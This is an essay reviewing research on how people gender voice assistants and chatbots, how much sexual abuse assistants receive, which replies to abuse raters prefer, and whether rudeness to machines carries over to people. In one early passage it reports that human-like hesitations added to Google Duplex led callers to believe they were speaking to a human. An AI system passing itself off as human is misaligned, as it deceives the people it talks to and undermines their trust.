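If name, voice and behaviour can all lead people to gender a machine, it makes sense to study them together. *Mirages* (2023), a position paper by Abercrombie, Cercas Curry, Tanvi Dinkar, Rieser and Zeerak Talat, does this. It discusses gender alongside misplaced trust, deception and the dominance of white, standard-accented speech.

The paper sorts the cues into voice, content, style and role. Voice includes accent and hesitations such as "um". Google added these hesitations to Duplex, a system that makes phone calls, and they led people to believe they were talking to a human. Content covers opinions, expressions of empathy, claims to eat or have a family, and the word "I". Style includes pleasantries, and roles include the obedient secretary and the unqualified expert. Each cue adds to the impression that a system is human-like, but no single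 cue is enough to create it.

This explains why the denials in the companies' guidelines are too weak. A chatbot that replies "As an AI language model, I don't have personal experiences" still calls itself "I". The authors rewrote such a reply to begin "Generative language models do not have a physical form". They asked designers to consider which cues suit a given product, but did not call for removing all of them.

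Some cues are also useful. People tend to overestimate a chatbot's accuracy. A phrase like "I'm not sure, but" can correct that, though it also makes the system seem more human. *Mirages* offers no way to weigh these effects against each other. It reports no new experiment and acknowledges that nobody had a method for measuring the cues and relating them to particular harms.

### The gender people give chatbots

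ChatGPT became popular as a text-only system without a human name, so it can show how people assign gender when the most obvious cues are missing. *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) reports five experiments with 1,552 people. When participants had to choose between male and female, 75 per cent chose male. When another group could also choose "neutral", 93 per cent did, 7 per cent chose male and nobody chose female. When 400 people were asked to invent a human name for ChatGPT, most chose a man's name. Of the names they considered male or female, 81 per cent were male. Chad was the most popular, but 78 per cent were still male after names beginning with "Ch" were excluded.

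Most people therefore do not seem to think of ChatGPT as a man, but they lean that way when pushed to choose. This tendency also depends on what the chatbot does. After watching a video in which ChatGPT comforted a user, participants saw it as more female than male. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result by Han and colleagues, in which people leaned towards seeing a chatbot as male but saw it as roughly neutral when it played a nurse.

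Newer chatbots give similar results. In October 2026, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri had 1,060 American adults hold short text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5 (*A Cracked Mirror*, 2026). The researchers instructed the models to behave anywhere from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6). Models told to be neither scored 2.73 on average, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint of 3. The instruction itself may have changed the models' style, so this score doesn't show how people see them in ordinary use.

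In the experiment, participants' ratings followed the instructions, and participants pointed to words like "sweetie" or to short, blunt answers. Text alone can therefore convey a gender, which suggests that Abercrombie and colleagues found little gendered language in the 2021 study partly because the assistants' scripted replies contained little of it.

These experiments relied on ratings and invented names, so their percentages cannot be compared with the 2021 pronoun counts. They are still evidence against the idea that people called Alexa and Siri "she" because of human-like replies. ChatGPT converses far more like a person than either did in 2021, and people who have to pick a gender for it usually pick male. The female names and voices that Amazon and Apple chose are a likelier explanation for "she".

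## The public argument that female assistants reinforce sexism

In a June 2020 essay for general readers, which the trade association techUK later republished, Curry and Rieser argued that female assistants' submissive and often sexualised replies to abuse "perpetuate existing biases" about women. They also warned of spillover, in which people carry habits from their dealings with machines into their dealings with other people. However, they conceded that the effect on society "still remains to be seen".

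In the New Statesman article *Does how you talk to your AI assistant matter?*, Jeraj (2021) reported that the work began when Cercas Curry, reading Alexa Prize transcripts to look for bugs, found users sexually harassing the team's bot and even threatening to rape it. "As soon as you anthropomorphise you also have the problem of gender," Rieser told the magazine. The Heriot-Watt University team was more cautious in the 2022 article for UKRI, where it attributed to UNESCO the claim that submissive replies normalise verbal assault between people and wrote that the project was exploring this claim.

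The same year, Baraniuk's BBC Future article *Why your voice assistant might be sexist* quoted Rieser as saying of gendered, human-like assistants, "There is basically a reinforcement cycle here." She did not explain the cycle there, but her group's writing implies four steps. A female persona draws sexual abuse, the assistant answers weakly, users learn that the abuse is acceptable, and they treat women worse. The steps form a cycle if a more sexist public then wants more obedient female assistants. Rieser's group studied the abuse and the assistants' answers itself, but relied on other people's research for the effects on users.

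### How much abuse assistants receive

In 2018, Cercas Curry and Rieser estimated in *#MeToo* that about 4 per cent of 360,000 conversations with their competition bot included sexually explicit remarks. A later count found abuse, most of it sexual, in about 5 per cent of 600,000 conversations. Both counts relied on keywords. The team's profanity filter caught 78 per cent of the offensive material in a test on 1,000 dialogues that people had labelled, so the true share may be a little higher.

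Steve Worswick, the developer of the chatbot Mitsuku, reported that up to 30 per cent of its conversations were abusive or sexual. Curry and Rieser suggested that he may have used a broader definition of abuse. Mitsuku also appeared on screen as a young blonde cartoon woman and its users typed, while the Heriot-Watt bot had only a voice. Jeraj suggested Western stereotypes of young East Asian women as another explanation, but this fits poorly with a blonde character. Jeraj also presented the 5 per cent figure as applying to Alexa in general, though it came from the Heriot-Watt bot.

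These numbers show that abuse is common, but not that a female persona attracts it. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) came closer to testing this by comparing three systems. Eight gender studies students labelled 6,837 examples of what users had said. Sexual harassment made up about 40 per cent of the abuse and sexism 19 per cent, and 92 per cent of the abuse targeted the system itself. Alana, the team's bot, had a female name and voice. It received significantly more sexual and sexist abuse than ELIZA, a text chatbot with a female-sounding name, or CarbonBot, a text assistant with no stated gender.

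The three systems differed in much more than gender, though, and none was male. Alana chatted aloud with Amazon's customers, while ELIZA played a psychotherapist on an academic website between 2002 and 2007. CarbonBot was designed to sell carbon offsets on Facebook Messenger and warned users that it was recording them for research. The team sought out Alana and ELIZA conversations that contained abusive keywords, but used all of CarbonBot's conversations.

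*'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'*, a Live Science article by the legal scholar Ramona Vijeyarasa, cites a more direct comparison from 2023. In that experiment, 18 per cent of interactions with a female-embodied agent focused on sex, compared with 10 per cent for a male one and 2 per cent for a robot with no gender. Half of the gap between the female agent and the robot may come from having a human gender at all, since the male agent also drew five times as much sexual talk as the robot. This supports Rieser's remark to the New Statesman.

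Other kinds of rudeness may not depend on the assistant's gender. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) describes an experiment in which people shopped using a mock smart speaker that made mistakes. Men interrupted it more often than women did, whether its voice was feminine, masculine or ambiguous.

The Strathclyde study, which linked lower pitch with aggressiveness, was partly meant to help designers reduce abuse. Researchers on the Heriot-Watt University project hoped that designers could do this by changing a voice's pitch. The ratings alone do not show whether to raise or lower it, because an aggressive-sounding voice might either deter abusers or provoke them.

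### How assistants answer it

For the 2018 paper, Cercas Curry and Rieser condensed customers' remarks into 35 prompts, ranging from questions about gender to insults and demands for sex. They put these to commercial assistants, hand-scripted chatbots and chatbots trained on data, and collected 689 replies. The commercial assistants mostly gave no answer, said they did not know or offered search results, although Siri usually told users off for insults. The team had also included chatbots made for sexual conversation as examples of what not to do, and was surprised that only these consistently objected to harassment, sometimes aggressively.

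The team had trained one of the chatbots itself, using Reddit posts after filtering out the profanity. Its replies still often sounded flirtatious. When told "I love watching porn", it answered "Please tell me more about that!" That reply is inoffensive by itself, so filtering the data could not prevent it. The chatbot needed a rule for recognising and answering harassment.

Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) extended the test to 109 prompts and 2,441 replies in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* to find out which answers people consider appropriate. They recruited 472 online workers to rate how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace. The table gives average ratings by age, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 190 raters whose details the team could use.

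| Type of reply | 18–24 | 25–34 | 35–44 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| No answer | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Telling the user off | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| "I don't know" | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Avoiding a direct answer | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Joke | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Flirting | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

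Every age group rated polite refusal highest. People aged 45 and over strongly disliked jokes, and the youngest raters were less happy with evasion. The dislike of jokes is the more convincing result because the gap is much larger. The team compared twelve types of reply across four age groups without correcting for the number of comparisons, so chance could produce two or three small "significant" differences. Men and women did not differ significantly.

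Raters' preferences also depended on the remark. After demands for sex, they preferred an evasive answer to a polite refusal, by 0.48 to 0.47. They accepted jokes after questions about the bot's gender or sexuality, but not after sexual comments.

The highest-rated system was Alley, a chatbot with a cat persona for people learning English, which scored 0.45 against 0.42 to 0.43 for the four commercial assistants. Alley refused politely 31 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for Cortana and 2 per cent for Alexa. It detected abuse with a simple list of bad words, and Curry and Rieser noted that it was the only bot in the test with an explicit policy on abuse. They also took its success as evidence that an assistant does not need a human-like persona. That conclusion is weaker, because raters compared individual replies chosen at random, so Alley probably scored highest because of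 its wording, which a human-like assistant could also use.

The ratings came from onlookers, so they do not show which reply would make an abuser stop. Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledged this and planned to test replies on real users. Earlier research gave them little guidance, because telling users off had failed when characters in teaching software did it but had worked against hate speech on Twitter.

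Later in the project, the Heriot-Watt University team reported that people generally gave lower ratings to replies in female voices, and suggested that people may find it less acceptable for women to object to abuse. If so, a company that follows the advice to make its female assistant more assertive may find that customers like it less. The company could avoid this by also changing the voice, but then users would not hear the assistant object to abuse in a woman's voice.

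Companies had meanwhile begun to change the assistants' answers. Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* repeated the Quartz test in July 2020. When called a bitch, Siri replied "I won't respond to that", Google Assistant replied "Please don't talk to me that way", and Alexa made a dismissive noise. The assistants were less consistent with milder remarks. Alexa still said "Thanks" when told it was pretty, and Google Assistant responded to "You're a naughty girl" by looking up a Beyoncé song.

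Today's chatbots vary widely in how they respond to abuse. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in July 2026 with users who had a harmless task, such as fixing code, and became more abusive over five messages. By the last message, Claude Fable 5 had objected to the user's tone in 47 of 48 conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro never objected, although it ended half of the conversations. Grok 4.5 was still working on the task in 44. The study does not repeat the 2018 test, because the abuse was not specifically sexual and the models had no female voice, but it does show that companies can avoid weak responses.

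### Whether rudeness to machines carries over to people

In the 2018 paper, Cercas Curry and Rieser wrote that behaviour towards machines can transfer to relationships with people. They cited a 1996 book by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, and research linking violent video games to readiness for violence. But Reeves and Nass, as Brookings summarises their work, found that people treat computers much as they treat other people, which is transfer in the opposite direction. The 2020 essay's example of spillover has the same problem. Users of Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice sent it gifts and invited it to dinner. They treated a machine like a person, but the example does not show that the machine changed how they treated anyone else.

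There is some evidence that habits learned with an assistant carry over to people, as Rieser's argument requires. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) had an on-screen assistant teach 22 children to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly. When a parent then spoke slowly, 68 per cent of the children said "bungo" to the parent, usually as a joke. Only 18 per cent said it to a researcher they did not know. Children can pick up a habit from an assistant, but they also judge where it is suitable. The study also used a harmless nonsense word, which is very different from an insult.

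The closest test in adults is *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026). Participants were randomly assigned to praise ChatGPT, blame it, get angry with it or stay neutral while working on two tasks. Each then wrote an email, without AI help, to a subordinate who had forgotten to test a product. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT scored higher for hostility than those from people who had praised it (2.08 versus 1.21).

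This is evidence of spillover, though for a narrower claim than Rieser's. The significant differences Bernays and colleagues reported for the emails were between participants who blamed ChatGPT and those who praised it, so praise may have made people kinder, rather than blame making them harsher. The participants were also following instructions, and they wrote the email soon afterwards. A bad mood could explain the result without any lasting change in what they considered acceptable.

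Everyday use may have less effect. According to Neuroscience News' *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?*, two researchers at Brigham Young University surveyed and observed 274 people and found no sign that assistants were making adults ruder, though they were less sure about children.

### Whether a female assistant changes how people treat women

Even if rudeness spreads, Rieser's argument also requires the assistant's gender to matter. It could matter, for example, by bringing stereotypes to mind. *Gender stereotypes and voice assistants* (2023) describes two online experiments, with 140 and 397 people, that compared male, female and ambiguous voices. The results were mixed, with signs of a small effect at most.

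In *The design of neutrality*, Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) showed 359 people masculine, feminine and neutral avatar faces. The avatar's gender alone did not significantly change the qualities people saw in it, but their own prejudices did affect their ratings. Similarly, in *How Can I Help You?*, Pinelli, Sarda and Bry (2023) found that people expect a chatbot to be more feminine in stereotypically female situations, and that the strength of this expectation depends on their hostility towards women.

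Gender can make more difference when people have something to gain. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain more by betraying a partner who cooperates. Participants saw labels showing each partner's gender and whether the partner was a human or an AI. They also predicted what the partner would do, so the researchers could separate exploitation (betraying a partner one expects to cooperate) from distrust (refusing to cooperate because one expects betrayal).

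The table combines human and AI partners. Each figure in the last two columns is the share of choices that were uncooperative, multiplied by the share of those choices that the researchers attributed to that motive.

| Partner's label | Cooperated | Exploited the partner | Distrusted the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Male | 40% | 11% | 49% |
| Non-binary | 50% | 22% | 28% |
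| No gender | 49% | 19% | 33% |

Bazazi and colleagues stressed their finding that people who refused to cooperate were most likely to be exploiting their partner when that partner was a female AI. But participants also cooperated most with partners labelled female, so as a share of all choices, they exploited female partners about as often as non-binary and genderless ones. They exploited male partners less often because they expected those partners to betray them. Removing the female label might therefore do little to reduce exploitation.

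Participants mostly showed the same pattern with humans and machines. In Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025), Karpus warned that human-like AI risks both "transferring and reinforcing" existing biases. The experiment is good evidence that bias transfers from people to machines, but it did not test reinforcement. The same is true of another experiment by Yasseri, with Cui. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) reports that female AI managers could receive harsher judgements than male ones after unfavourable outcomes.

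None of these experimenters had people use a female assistant and then measured how they treated a woman. Bernays and colleagues' method could test this with only modest changes. Researchers could have participants work with a female, male or ambiguous voice, then have half of them write to a woman and half to a man. A single session might still miss the effect UNESCO predicted, which would take years of daily use to develop.

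### The case for changing the design anyway

Baraniuk raised a different objection in the BBC article, that prejudice exists throughout society, so redesigning Siri's voice will not remove it. Charlotte Webb, co-founder of the group Feminist Internet, told Baraniuk she saw no technological solution: "I think it's a human problem." Baraniuk added that assistants are servants by definition, which limits how equal any conversation with them can be.

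Rieser had not claimed that a new voice would end sexism, though this objection is a good reply to anyone who thinks so. A product can slightly worsen a prejudice it didn't cause, and its maker can stop that even if the prejudice remains. The objection is stronger as a point about priorities, because if the effect of assistants is small, the effort might do more good elsewhere, for instance in dealing with the harassment of actual women.

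Curry and Rieser argued for acting early, while the technology was young enough for developers to change its conventions. They wanted companies to go beyond doing no harm and build AI that improves relations between men and women. As a model for a female persona, they suggested Donna Paulsen, the likeable but far from meek assistant in the television series *Suits*. For those willing to depart further from expectations, they suggested K.I.T.T., the talking car in *Knight Rider*, and J.A.R.V.I.S. from the Marvel films.

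A company that wants its assistant to improve how men treat women still needs evidence that a bolder assistant does that, and nobody has tested it. The case for changing how assistants answer abuse is much stronger. Raters of all ages preferred polite refusals over flirtatious replies, and Alley used a list of words to give such refusals. A company can make that change because it gives customers a better product, even if spillover turns out to be negligible.

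Vijeyarasa goes much further in Live Science, calling for laws that treat gendered harm from AI as high-risk, require companies to assess it and penalise those that fail to reduce it. A regulator enforcing such a law would have to measure the harm a particular assistant does, and Rieser's project had only begun to work out how to do that.
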